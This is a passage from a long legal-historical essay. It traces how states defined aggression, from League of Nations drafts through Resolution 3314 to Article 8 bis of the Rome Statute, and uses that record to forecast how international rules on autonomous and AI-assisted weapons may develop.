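# What the long fight to define aggression predicts for international rules on autonomous and AI-assisted weapons

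## The terms of the comparison

Aggression, in international law, is a state's use of armed force against another state in breach of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty. States argued for most of a century over what counts as aggression. In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals, agreed on a definition precise enough to put a leader on trial, but as part of the same deal they restricted the court's power to use it. A newer argument concerns weapons that find and attack targets on their own, and software that proposes targets for people to approve. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years and have not yet decided whether the rules they are drafting will be legally binding.

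The history of defining aggression may offer some guidance about the effort to write rules for autonomous and AI-assisted weapons. The parallel is an inference from two separate histories and appears in neither the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, nor the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place.

### Starting a war and fighting one

One body of law governs whether a state may use force. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council, and states dispute whether any further exception exists. A separate body of law, international humanitarian law, governs how armies fight, whoever started the war. Soldiers may not target civilians or launch an attack they expect to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and they must take practical steps to check their targets.

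Lawyers deliberately keep these two bodies of law apart. A soldier in an invading army who respects humanitarian law commits no war crime merely by taking part in the invasion, and a country fighting off an invasion can still commit war crimes.

Both bodies of law also treat states and people differently. A state that breaks a rule must stop and repair the damage, but nobody goes to prison for the state's breach. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove what a particular defendant did and, usually, what that person knew and intended.

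International law separates an *act of aggression* by a state from the *crime of aggression* by a leader, which is much harder to establish. *The Nuremberg Academy contextualises the ICC ASP special session* (Gavira Díaz and Petrossian, 2025) explains the crime, defined in Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, for general readers. The article covers the "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" of an act of aggression by someone "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. The act must also be a manifest violation of the UN Charter "by its character, gravity and scale". So a border skirmish may put a state in the wrong without making its president a criminal. A conscript who joins an invasion is not guilty of aggression, however large the invasion, but he can be guilty of war crimes, which people of any rank can commit.

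| | Law on starting a war | Law on fighting a war |
|---|---|---|
| **A state's wrong** | Act of aggression | Breach of international humanitarian law |
| **An individual's crime** | Crime of aggression (leaders only) | War crime (any rank) |

Most of the dispute over AI weapons is about the law on how wars are fought, and the delegates in Geneva argue mainly about targets and human control. Aggression belongs to the law on when states may use force. That law could also apply to AI weapons. If an autonomous drone strayed over a border and attacked, the neighbouring state would ask whether it had suffered an unlawful use of force, and possibly an act of aggression. But because most of the dispute falls under a different body of law, we can learn more from the comparison about how governments behave when asked to accept a binding rule than about what the rule should contain.

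### The institutions

The **Security Council** has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the other ten members serve two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member, so any one of the five can block it. The Council has primary responsibility for determining that a state has committed an act of aggression, and its binding decisions apply to all UN members.

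The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the ICC, even in a country that never joined the court, as it did for Darfur, in Sudan, in 2005 and for Libya in 2011. The first conviction from such a referral came in October 2025, twenty years after the Darfur vote, according to *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* by the court's president, Akane (2026).

The **International Court of Justice** (ICJ), also in The Hague, hears disputes between states and gives legal opinions to UN bodies, but it cannot try individuals. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges, who decide by majority. Every UN member belongs to the court automatically, but a state can be a defendant only if it has accepted the court's jurisdiction, whether for that one dispute, through a clause in a treaty, or by a standing declaration. A judgment binds both sides,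 and if the loser ignores it, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

The **ICC** tries people for four crimes: aggression, genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It takes cases that a country's own courts cannot or will not deal with. Its eighteen judges sit in smaller chambers and decide by majority. Normally the court can act if the crime took place on a member's territory or if the suspect is a member's national. It can therefore try a soldier from a non-member country for a war crime committed in a member state. The members gave the court narrower jurisdiction over aggression.

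The court has no police and depends on its members to make arrests. By Akane's count, 32 publicly known warrants remained unexecuted at the end of the court's last reporting year.

The member states run the ICC through an Assembly, which meets every year and alone can amend the Rome Statute. The Assembly seeks consensus and can fall back on a two-thirds vote, but in practice a determined minority can slow it down. When it reviewed the aggression rules in July 2025, most of the states that spoke in the informal talks favoured harmonisation, the proposal to give the court the same jurisdiction over aggression as over its other crimes. The Coalition for the ICC's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* reports that a group led by France, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and New Zealand asked for more time, and that the Assembly agreed by consensus to return to the matter in 2029.

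The ICC has 125 members, but that number will probably fall because seven have begun to leave: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (the Pacific island state formerly called Nauru) and Tajikistan. The list comes from *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. A withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives the letter. Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November 2026, and the United Nations' *C.N.506.2026.TREATIES-XVIII.10 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) puts its exit at 20 November 2027. If all seven leave and no state joins, the court will have 118 members by the end of 2027. A state that leaves is still bound by the obligations it had as a member, including cooperation in proceedings already under way.

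The withdrawing states have different reasons. The three Sahel states, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, accuse the court of selective prosecution aimed at the Global South. They announced their exit in 2025, months before the United States began a campaign in July 2026 to "dismantle" the court. The other four gave notice after that campaign began. The Coalition for the ICC's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* cites reports that Chad acted after an American request.

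The campaign has had modest results so far. In late September, a Reuters story in Arab News was headlined *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026). Hungary, which had earlier given notice of withdrawal, reversed its decision, and Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026) urged the European Union to make use of the reversal.

The court has faced heavier pressure. Washington had already sanctioned nine of its eighteen judges when it sanctioned the whole institution on 9 October 2026. The Assembly's current session, which runs to 7 December, was moved from New York to The Hague. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) dates that decision to 28 September, before the sanctions on the whole institution, and attributes it to the sanctions on the court's elected officials and to visa restrictions on some delegates.

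The **Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons** (CCW) is a treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva and add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so a text fails if any one of them formally objects.

In November 2026 the consensus rule decided the outcome of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the conference did not adopt it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traced the failure to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead told a group of government experts to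 "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and left its legal force to be decided later.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all have advanced military AI or autonomous weapons programmes, and none of them belongs to the ICC. All five belong to the CCW, where each can block a text, but the CCW has no court.

### Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. One example is the Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries that circles over an area, detects the signal of an enemy radar and dives into the radar. A crew decides when to launch it and where it will search, but nobody picks the particular radar. The Harpy is decades old and needs nothing that most people would now call AI, so definitions based on autonomy and on AI would cover different weapons.

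In AI-assisted targeting, software proposes or ranks targets and a human approves them. The Israeli military has used one such system, Gospel, in Gaza. Gospel processes intelligence data and recommends buildings and other sites to strike, and officers decide whether to attack.

The difference affects who answers for a mistake. With the Gospel, an identifiable person approved the strike, so an investigator can ask what that person knew and checked. With the Harpy, the last human decision came earlier and was more general, so the investigator has to ask whether it was reasonable to launch such a weapon over that area at that time. Many cases fall between these two, such as when an officer approves each recommendation after a few seconds' glance, so that the officer and the software contribute about equally to the decision.

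Public debate often groups autonomous and AI-assisted weapons together as "AI weapons", a convenient label when the difference does not matter. After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle" (quoted in Løvold). Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons would do about the wider problem of "algorithmic warfare". It might do very little, because the experts' mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems, and that wording excludes a system like the Gospel as long as a human really makes the choice.

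### The three parts of a rule

An international rule can lead to a judgment against someone only if three things are in place: a definition that distinguishes violations from lawful conduct, a body that can judge whether a violation took place, and the consent of the states concerned to both the definition and that body's power over them. Governments can accept the definition without accepting the body's power.

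Russia's war against Ukraine is a good test case because the ICC has a definition of the crime of aggression and judges who could apply it, but lacks jurisdiction to try Russian leaders for that crime. Gavira Díaz and Petrossian explain that, unless the Security Council refers the case, both the attacking state and the victim must be ICC members that have ratified the 2010 amendments on aggression. Russia is not a member, and it could veto a referral.

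The International Criminal Court can investigate Russian nationals for war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory because Ukraine's consent is enough, and it has issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. For the crime of aggression, the court's members chose to require the consent of the accused state.

States can also withdraw their consent. When Putin visited Tajikistan in 2025, the authorities there did not arrest him. ICC judges found in March 2026 that the country had broken its obligations, and by November it had given notice to leave the court.

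Each element exists in partial form for autonomous weapons. UN guidance contains a working description of them, and in September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a set of elements for a future instrument without deciding that instrument's legal force. Within the limits of their jurisdiction, existing courts could in principle hear a case about a strike by such a weapon under the law that governs all weapons. States have not consented to any binding rule written specifically for autonomous weapons.

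### The question and four answers

Over several decades, and unevenly, states agreed on a definition of aggression, gave a court jurisdiction over it and began consenting to that jurisdiction, though many still have not. This history may suggest which of these three steps states will take on AI weapons, in what order, and where they will stop.

The hopeful view is that patient drafting works, since governments did eventually define aggression after decades of failure. A more pessimistic reading is that states will accept a definition as long as no judge can apply it to them without their consent. Others, including Russia in Geneva, think a new rule is largely unnecessary because humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The last view is that states that want binding rules should write a treaty among themselves without waiting for those that object.

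These answers differ on whether the text agreed in 2026 defines a violation clearly enough, and on whether any court could judge a strike in which software proposed the target. They also depend on how well the history of one rule can predict the history of another.

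## The case that patient drafting produces a definition

Governments first tried to define aggression in 1923, at the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. They agreed on a definition for judging states in 1974 and on another for trying leaders in 2010. They failed often in between, and well-informed people told them more than once to stop. On a hopeful reading, the failed drafts still helped, because negotiators kept reusing older wording and so had most of a text ready, with only the last disputes to settle, when relations between the great powers improved.

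### Drafts under the League of Nations

The League of Nations' members had promised to protect one another against "external aggression" without agreeing what that meant. In 1923 a League commission drafted the *Treaty of Mutual Assistance* to make the promise firmer. Article 1 declared that "aggressive war is an international crime". The parties would also have had to help the victim, so somebody needed to decide quickly which side that was. The British international lawyer Elizabeth Wilmshurst writes in *Definition of Aggression*, her introduction to a UN history of the subject, that the commission could not write a test for this and instead gave the League's Council some factors to weigh. Governments' most frequent criticism of Article 1 was the difficulty of defining an act of aggression, according to a League paper reprinted in Derechos Human Rights' *The Search for World Peace*. The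 treaty never came into force.

A year later the League tried a test that did not require anyone to judge the quarrel itself. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1924, the aggressor would usually be the state that went to war after refusing to arbitrate or after defying the result. Politis and Benes, in *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments*, told the League's Assembly that the disarmament problem had taken "a wider and even an unexpected form". But a new British government rejected the Protocol in 1925. A 1928 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, doubted that the Protocol's test would have identified the aggressor in July 1914.

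In 1927 the Assembly unanimously prohibited all wars of aggression but did not define the term. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, thought it wise not to define it. "It is easier to recognise wars of aggression than to define them," he told the House of Commons, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 16 November 1927 vol 210 cc1001-3*. When another member asked what use the words were if nobody could define them, Chamberlain replied that this was "a matter for argument". He also predicted that a rigid definition would be "a trap for the innocent and a signpost for the guilty", according to Papers Past's *Disarmament Debate*.

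Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, took the opposite view. At the League's disarmament conference in 1933 he proposed a list of forbidden acts, and a committee of seventeen states worked on it. Politis (1933), in *Report of the Committee on Security Questions*, set out the resulting draft. The aggressor was the first state to commit any of five acts:

- declaring war
- invading another state
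- attacking its territory, ships or aircraft
- blockading its coast
- supporting armed bands that had invaded it

No political, military or economic consideration could excuse any of these acts. The aggressor was the state that acted first, so a state that invaded in reply to an invasion was not an aggressor.

Politis argued that such a list could help even if no international body ever applied it, because governments would know in advance what they must not do and the public could judge for itself whether a government had broken the rule. Six of the seventeen states, among them Britain, Germany and Italy, still preferred a flexible definition that left room for circumstances. The conference collapsed without adopting anything, but that July the Soviet Union and a group of mostly neighbouring states signed the London Conventions, which contained the list. The conventions did not stop the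 Soviet Union from invading Poland in 1939 and occupying the Baltic states in 1940, although all four had signed.

The wording lasted much longer than the promise. Like the 1933 list, the 1974 definition includes invasion, attack, blockade and armed bands, and it keeps the clause against excuses, only slightly reworded.

### A crime tried without a definition

Delegates writing the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945 had another chance to define aggression. Bolivia and the Philippines proposed definitions, and Czechoslovakia pointed to the convention it had signed in 1933. The United States and Britain led the majority against them. The responsible committee thought modern techniques of warfare made it very hard to cover every case, so it left the Security Council to decide what counted as aggression. A definition was then no longer urgent, because the Council could act on any "breach of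 the peace" without naming an aggressor.

That summer the four main Allied powers met in London to write the charter for the trial of the Nazi leaders. Benjamin Ferencz, an American who later prosecuted at Nuremberg, described the talks in a history now online as Derechos Human Rights' *Defining International Aggression*. The chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, wanted a definition because he feared that the defendants would claim to have been provoked. He suggested using the Soviet definition from 1933. The Soviet negotiator, General Nikitchenko, opposed it because he wanted to punish the Nazis and saw no reason to make law for the future when the delegates at San Francisco had declined to. André Gros of France doubted that aggressive war was a crime, since nobody had ever attached a penalty to it. The United States gave way, and the four powers agreed to punish "planning, preparation,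 initiation or waging of a war of aggression" without defining aggression.

Jackson read out the Soviet list anyway in his opening speech. Other precedents came from the League's failures. In the trial transcript on the history website PHDN, prosecutors cite the 1923 draft treaty, which never came into force, and the 1927 resolution.

Defence lawyers argued that nobody could be guilty of a crime that no law had defined. The judges answered that the defendants must have known they were defying the law when they planned their invasions. The facts were so plain that the judges did not need a definition. Austria, which Germany had taken without a fight, was a harder case. The main tribunal called that invasion an "aggressive step" but did not treat it as an aggressive war, which the indictment had not alleged. In a later trial, a majority of the American judges decided that an invasion could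 be criminal even if nobody resisted. Judge Leon Powers dissented, saying it was an abuse of language to speak of a crime against peace where there had been no breach of the peace.

Prosecutors in four of these later trials charged 52 people with crimes against peace, and the judges convicted five. In Tokyo the majority ruled that Japan had waged aggressive war by any definition. So the lack of a definition did not prevent trials, but it left the judges to settle the doubtful cases after the event, and they disagreed.

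### Four committees in twenty-two years

The Soviet Union brought its list to the UN in November 1950, a few months after the Korean War began, while accusing the United States of aggression there. The General Assembly passed the proposal to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. In 1951 the Commission decided to look for a general formula rather than a list. Ricardo Alfaro of Panama proposed one covering any threat or use of force, by any method and for any reason, except self-defence or action by the UN. His colleagues voted it down. The Commission's rapporteur, Spiropoulos, concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition".

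Many smaller states disagreed, and the Assembly resolved in January 1952 that a definition was both "possible and desirable". It set up a special committee of fifteen states, which met for four weeks in 1953 and could not agree on how much the definition should cover. The Soviet Union now wanted to include economic pressure and war propaganda. Mexico wanted the definition to cover only the use of force, and Bolivia wanted to add measures that deprived a state of its economic resources. The committee sent all the drafts to the Assembly without voting on them.

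A committee of nineteen tried next, from 8 October to 9 November 1956. While it met, Soviet tanks crushed the uprising in Hungary, and Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. The Netherlands called a definition meant to guide UN bodies "useless, dangerous and impossible". Western governments said a definition would create a false sense of security and restrict the UN's freedom to act. In 1957 the United States proposed postponing the subject indefinitely. The Assembly compromised by appointing a committee of twenty-one whose only task was to decide when the time was right to resume work. It met in 1959, 1962 and 1965, and each time put the question off for another two or three years.

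The Assembly shelved its plans for an international criminal code and an international criminal court until it had a definition of aggression. Ferencz complained in *Getting Aggressive About the Crime of Aggression* that governments used the Cold War as an excuse to put all three projects "in the deep freeze".

The Soviet Union put the question back on the agenda in 1967, soon after the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours. Some delegates suspected a propaganda move, but the Assembly created a fourth committee, of thirty-five states. Its first session ended with agreement "on practically nothing", in Ferencz's words, and within weeks Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Many delegates then argued for giving up. In 1971 the legal scholar Georg Schwarzenberger compared the committee's work to a comic opera.

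By then the sceptical governments had changed tactics. An American adviser considered the search for a definition "absolute nonsense" but reasoned that "you can't beat something with nothing", so in 1969 the United States, Britain, Japan and three others submitted their own draft. That drew them into bargaining over wording. The Soviet Union wanted the definition to depend on who had struck first, while the six wanted it to depend on what the state using force had intended. A group of thirteen mostly smaller states wanted to allow self-defence only against an armed attack. Ferencz, whose account is also on the Derechos Human Rights website, links the easing of tensions in the committee to détente, the improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s.

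The negotiators also gave up on including economic and ideological aggression. They dropped a rule on proportionate self-defence because the Soviet Union opposed it, and they referred to the Charter instead of saying when self-defence was lawful. In the spring of 1974 small groups worked through days, nights and weekends on the remaining points. The committee adopted the text by consensus on 12 April, and the Assembly approved it without a vote on 14 December. The International Commission of Jurists (1973) had observed the year before that nations had spent "exactly half a century" on the task.

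Most of that time was spent waiting, as the four committees met for a total of only about a year between 1953 and 1974, with the last committee accounting for more than half of it. In practice, patience meant keeping the subject on the agenda until the great powers wanted an agreement.

### How Resolution 3314 works

The Secretary-General compared three long-recognised ways to define aggression in the United Nations' *Question of defining aggression* (1952). A general formula, such as Alfaro's, states the principle in a sentence. It leaves no gaps but gives a judge little help with a doubtful case. A list, such as Litvinov's, gives governments clear warning. Its critics objected that no list could be complete, so a state could commit aggression in some unlisted way, and that international bodies might have to apply the list mechanically. A mixed definition has a general formula followed by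 examples. By 1954 most delegates seemed to favour a mixed definition, and the Assembly adopted one twenty years later in the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression* (1974), also known as Resolution 3314.

The general formula comes in Article 1: aggression is one state's use of armed force against the "sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence" of another, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter. Article 3 has seven examples:

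- invasion, occupation or annexation
- bombardment, or the use of any weapons against another state's territory
- blockade of its ports or coasts
- an attack on its armed forces, or on its fleets of ships or aircraft
- keeping troops in a host country in breach of the host's consent
- letting another state use one's territory to attack a third
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to carry out attacks of comparable gravity

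Governments haggled over the details of almost every item. Landlocked states wanted to count the closing of their routes to the sea as a blockade. States with rich fisheries worried that arresting foreign trawlers might count as an attack on a fleet. The Assembly's legal committee addressed both concerns in its report without changing the definition. The item on armed bands almost prevented agreement. Wilmshurst explains that delegates resolved the dispute by covering the sending of such groups but not organising or supporting them.

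Four devices hold the definition together.

Article 2 makes the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter "prima facie evidence" of aggression, meaning proof that stands until something outweighs it. This wording was a compromise between the Soviet emphasis on who struck first and the Western emphasis on intention.

The Security Council may consider other circumstances, including whether the attack was grave enough, and decide that no aggression took place.

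**An open list.** Under Article 4 the seven examples are not exhaustive, and the Council may find that other acts are aggression too.

Article 7, the self-determination clause, protects the right of peoples under colonial or racist rule to struggle for independence and to receive support, in line with the Charter.

Each device let governments with opposite views accept the same sentence. Their statements on the day the committee adopted the text, printed in the United Nations' *Report of Special Committee* (1974), show how far apart they remained. Japan's delegate said he had agreed to omit the word "intent" only on the understanding that the Council would still consider it. Romania's delegate said that if the Council could not reach a decision, the presumption of aggression would remain. Under that reading, an attacker that vetoed a decision would still be presumed the aggressor. Madagascar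 understood Article 7 to permit peoples to fight for freedom "by all means available to them", while Japan insisted that they must respect the Charter. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor who wrote the introduction to Ferencz's collection on Derechos Human Rights, said that the committee had "carefully papered over" some issues and that reopening them would have been dangerous.

The definition was written for the Security Council but had very little effect on it. Wilmshurst found in 2008 that the Council had rarely, if ever, used it to determine an act of aggression. Judges made more use of the definition, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that its provision on armed bands reflected customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

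### From a placeholder to a crime

Resolution 3314 was a guide to judging states. Under Article 5, a "war of aggression" is a crime, while aggression more generally gives rise to "international responsibility", a phrase whose meaning the committee deliberately left open. Spain's delegate objected that nobody had defined a war of aggression. Japan's delegate preferred to leave the question of individual guilt for lesser acts to future study.

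That study became urgent when governments met in Rome in 1998 to create the ICC. Remiro Brotons's *On the definition of aggression* describes two camps, one that wanted a narrow crime the court could try only with the Security Council's prior approval, and another that wanted a broad crime the court could try without it. To save the treaty, the negotiators listed aggression among the court's crimes but barred the court from trying it until members had agreed on a definition and on the conditions for prosecution.

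A preparatory commission took up the problem, and a special working group continued the work from 2003 to 2009. The group was open to states that had not joined the court, and much of its most useful discussion took place at informal meetings in Princeton. *The Travaux Préparatoires of the Crime of Aggression* (Barriga and Kress, 2012) contains the complete documents of fifteen years of negotiations that ended in 2010.

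Two decisions by the working group made agreement easier. It separated the definition from the dispute about the Security Council, so the dispute did not delay the wording of the crime. It also took its description of a state's act from Resolution 3314, which every government had already accepted. Some delegates thought this was a mistake, because diplomats had written the resolution to guide a political body, and a criminal court needs more precision. The group responded by adding a threshold and limiting the crime to leaders. By early 2009 it had a draft definition.

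The member states of the International Criminal Court met in Kampala, Uganda, in 2010 to consider the draft definition of aggression. The United States, which had boycotted the working group for years and attended as an observer, had doubts about the definition. Members did not want to reopen it, so they offered agreed interpretations, called understandings, in an annex. According to Scoop's *Landmark ICC Review Conference Concludes Business* (2010), the conference adopted the definition by consensus shortly after midnight on 12 June. States accepted it with conditions on the court's power to apply it, including a right for members to opt out.

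### Article 8 bis, part by part

The second of the new article's two paragraphs defines the state's act of aggression, using the general formula and all seven examples from Resolution 3314. The negotiators left out the rule on first use, the Council's power to add to the list, and the self-determination clause. But they included the words "in accordance with" the 1974 resolution, and lawyers disagree about whether those words still allow additions to the list. The court's judges must interpret crimes strictly, which is a reason to expect them to treat the list as closed or nearly closed.

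The first paragraph covers the leader's crime. Its list of criminal conduct, from planning to execution, comes almost unchanged from Nuremberg. The accused must be able "effectively" to control or direct what the state does. "Effectively" refers to real power rather than title, so a party boss without a government post could qualify and a ceremonial president might not. Several people in the same government could qualify. Some of the later Nuremberg judges had used a looser test, whether a defendant could "shape or influence" policy, which would have made it easier to convict an industrialist or a senior adviser.

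The "manifest" threshold depends on the act's character, gravity and scale. The working group meant it to exclude minor incidents and uses of force whose legality reasonable lawyers dispute, such as an intervention to stop a massacre without the Council's approval. At Kampala the United States asked for an understanding that would protect such interventions, but other delegations refused, so judges would have to decide the question. A leader cannot escape conviction simply by saying he thought the war was lawful, because the court's Elements of Crimes, which helps judges apply the definitions, requires prosecutors to prove only that he knew the facts that made the violation manifest.

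Members adopted seven understandings. Three concern timing and referrals by the Security Council. Under another, the definition applies for the purposes of the Rome Statute and does not limit other rules of international law. Members also agreed that the amendments create no right or duty for national courts to try another state's aggression. Under the last two, which concern the threshold, the judges must consider all the circumstances, including the gravity of the acts and their consequences, and "no one component can be significant enough to satisfy the manifest standard by itself."

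That last sentence rules out relying on one component, which suggests that two may be enough, but another sentence in the same understanding seems to require all three. The understandings are annexed to a resolution and are not part of the treaty, and lawyers disagree about how much weight the judges must give them.

### An invasion and a border raid

Suppose one state sends 100,000 troops into its neighbour, occupies a province and annexes it. In another case, forty soldiers cross a border at night, destroy a guard post, kill two guards and return before dawn. Neither attacker has a plausible claim of self-defence.

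| | Invasion | Border raid |
|---|---|---|
| **Is it a listed act?** | Yes: invasion, occupation and annexation | Yes: an attack on territory and on land forces |
| **Resolution 3314** | First use of force is evidence of aggression, and the Council would have little reason to find otherwise | The same evidence applies, but the Council may find that the raid was not grave enough |
| **"Manifest" under Article 8 bis?** | Yes: character, gravity and scale all support it | Almost certainly not: gravity and scale are both low |
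| **Who could be guilty of the crime of aggression?** | The leaders who directed it, but not a battalion commander | Probably nobody |

Both attacks are on the list, so the list cannot be used to distinguish them. The 1974 resolution leaves that distinction to the Security Council, a political body whose permanent members have vetoes, and Article 8 bis leaves it to judges applying the words "character, gravity and scale".

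A harder case lies between the two. Suppose the forty soldiers blow up a dam instead of a guard post, and thousands drown. The character of the act is plain and the consequences are terrible, but the operation is tiny. A prosecutor would argue that character and gravity are enough, and that scale should include the flooded area as well as the number of soldiers. The defence would reply that scale means the size of the military operation and that all three components must be present. Nobody has tested either argument, because the ICC has never tried anyone for aggression.

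### Does a definition help?

Chamberlain objected that a definition would trap the innocent and be a "signpost for the guilty". No definition has yet trapped an innocent party, but this is weak evidence against the first objection, because the Security Council has scarcely used the 1974 definition and the International Criminal Court has never applied the 2010 one. The second objection has more support. The 1974 definition covers sending armed bands but not merely supporting them. In its 1986 judgment on American backing for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice ruled that supplying weapons to rebels broke international law but was not an armed attack. A government could learn from this how to hurt a neighbour while staying below the most serious category.

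In the 1950s, the Australian legal scholar Julius Stone doubted that defining aggression was worth the effort. His *Aggression and World Order* argued that a definition was not vital to human survival, and that governments would do better to rely on the broader idea of a breach of the peace. An introduction to the reprint, published with Ferencz, in *Paradoxes of a Sharp Legal Mind*, finds much in later events to support him. Two of the clearest invasions of the UN era fit his view. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950 and when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council acted on a finding of a breach of the peace, without needing to find aggression.

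Stone returned to the subject in 1977 with *Conflict through Consensus*, a critique of the 1974 definition. He argued that the delegates had agreed on words but kept their opposed positions, so their disputes had moved into the text. The Japanese and Romanian statements are good evidence for this, because the two governments approved Article 2 on the same day but would have applied it differently to a war on which the Council could not agree.

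Ferencz agreed with much of this. In *Aggression Defined by Consensus* he wrote that after all those years "aggression is whatever the UN Security Council says it is". In a later article in a Harvard law journal, he called the 1974 text "replete with loopholes" and said that governments had dismissed it as non-binding. He still defended the effort to define aggression, because without a definition governments could cite the gap as a reason not to build a court. In *A Nuremberg Legacy* (2016) he compared the ICC to the first computers, which filled most of a room, and expected international criminal law to improve as computers had.

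Part of this reply fails. Governments created the ICC in 1998 while aggression was still undefined, so the missing definition had never been a real obstacle, and Ferencz himself called it an excuse. His case is stronger when he argues that the 1974 text was there to borrow. The working group copied that text's account of the state's act almost whole, and it would probably have needed much longer to negotiate seven examples from nothing. Resolution 3314 did little for its intended purpose, but governments found it quite useful thirty-six years later for a purpose that some of its drafters had wanted to postpone.

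There is not much evidence that either definition has deterred an attack. On that question the sceptics have the stronger case.

### What this reading predicts for AI weapons

Ferencz, Stone and the Kampala negotiators wrote about aggression, so applying their experience to autonomous weapons is an inference.

Governments took 51 years to agree on a definition of aggression for states and another 36 to agree on one for leaders. The talks on autonomous weapons have gone faster so far. Governments first discussed these weapons at the CCW in 2014, a formal group of experts first met in 2017, and the group adopted its set of elements by consensus in September 2026. The group's nine years are close to the seven that the last aggression committee took.

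Turning an agreed description into a crime could take much longer. For aggression, this took 36 years counting from Resolution 3314, or 12 counting from the placeholder in Rome. One case cannot support a precise forecast, but the same intervals after 2026 would end in 2062 and 2038. The small amount of time negotiators spent in meetings is probably a better guide than either date. The aggression negotiators finished quickly once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a text. Supporters of the hopeful reading should therefore expect long pauses in the weapons talks and worry less about a failed session than about losing the forum or the draft.

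The most likely compromise on autonomous weapons is an ambiguous phrase about human control that each military power believes it already satisfies. The history of defining aggression suggests that governments can agree on such a phrase. Drafters could also borrow from it a presumption that a state can rebut, a non-exhaustive list of examples, and a clause preserving existing law. A rule might presume, for instance, that an attack was unlawful if no human had set limits on its targets, area or duration, and let the attacking state show otherwise.

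But somebody must eventually decide what an ambiguous phrase means. In 1974 the delegates could leave hard cases to the Security Council, and the International Court of Justice later clarified one of the examples. The CCW has no comparable body. If its parties agree on a vague standard, each government will interpret it for itself, at least until a case reaches a court set up under some other treaty.

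Nuremberg's judges convicted leaders of a crime that nobody had defined. A prosecutor dealing with an autonomous weapon would have an easier task, because the Rome Statute already defines war crimes such as intentionally attacking civilians. The charge would concern what the commander did and knew, so nobody would need to agree first on what an autonomous weapon is. If Nuremberg is a guide, the first conviction will come from a flagrant case, such as that of an officer who sends a weapon into a crowded town knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That conviction would be little help in judging an officer who approved a plausible but mistaken recommendation from software.

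The law on aggression already covers attacks with autonomous weapons. The 1974 committee agreed that "any weapons" in its list of acts of aggression meant conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction "and any other kind of weapon", and the negotiators at Kampala copied "any weapons" into Article 8 bis. A state that attacks a neighbour's territory with autonomous drones is therefore using armed force in one of the listed ways, whatever the parties in Geneva decide.

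An accident would be harder to judge. The Secretary-General's 1952 report treated "genuine error" and the accidental outbreak of hostilities as separate problems under the heading of aggressive intention, and the 1974 drafters never settled them. If a software fault sent a drone across a border and it killed people, the Security Council could treat the fault as one of the "other relevant circumstances" in Article 2. A leader who knew nothing of the flight could hardly be guilty under Article 8 bis. A leader who had ordered thousands of these drones to patrol the border despite warnings that they strayed would be harder to excuse, but prosecutors would still have to show that he planned or launched an attack, not just that he was careless.

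## The case that states accept a definition but not a judge

The definition of aggression was largely settled before the Kampala conference opened in 2010, but delegates argued until its last days about whose leaders the ICC could try. On a pessimistic reading of the record, jurisdiction was always the real obstacle, and governments will accept almost any wording as long as no judge can apply it to them without their consent.

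Later talks among the court's members support this. In 2017 they held seven meetings on whether to let the court begin trying the crime, and nobody asked to change the definition. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report on the facilitation on the activation of the jurisdiction* (2017), they agreed in "all main areas except one", which was whether the court could try leaders of members that had not ratified the Kampala amendments.

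### The Kampala compromise, clause by clause

A case can reach the ICC if a member state refers it, the prosecutor starts it on his or her own initiative, or the Security Council refers it. The Kampala delegates wrote Article 15 bis for the first two routes and the much less restrictive Article 15 ter for the third. Both articles appear in the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025).

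Paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 15 bis set two conditions for the court to exercise jurisdiction over aggression. First, thirty members had to ratify the amendments and another year had to pass. Palestine supplied the thirtieth ratification on 26 June 2016. Second, two-thirds of all members had to vote, after 1 January 2017, to activate the jurisdiction. The vote mattered more than the ratifications because members that had never ratified took part in it, which gave governments that disliked the 2010 bargain a second chance to change it.

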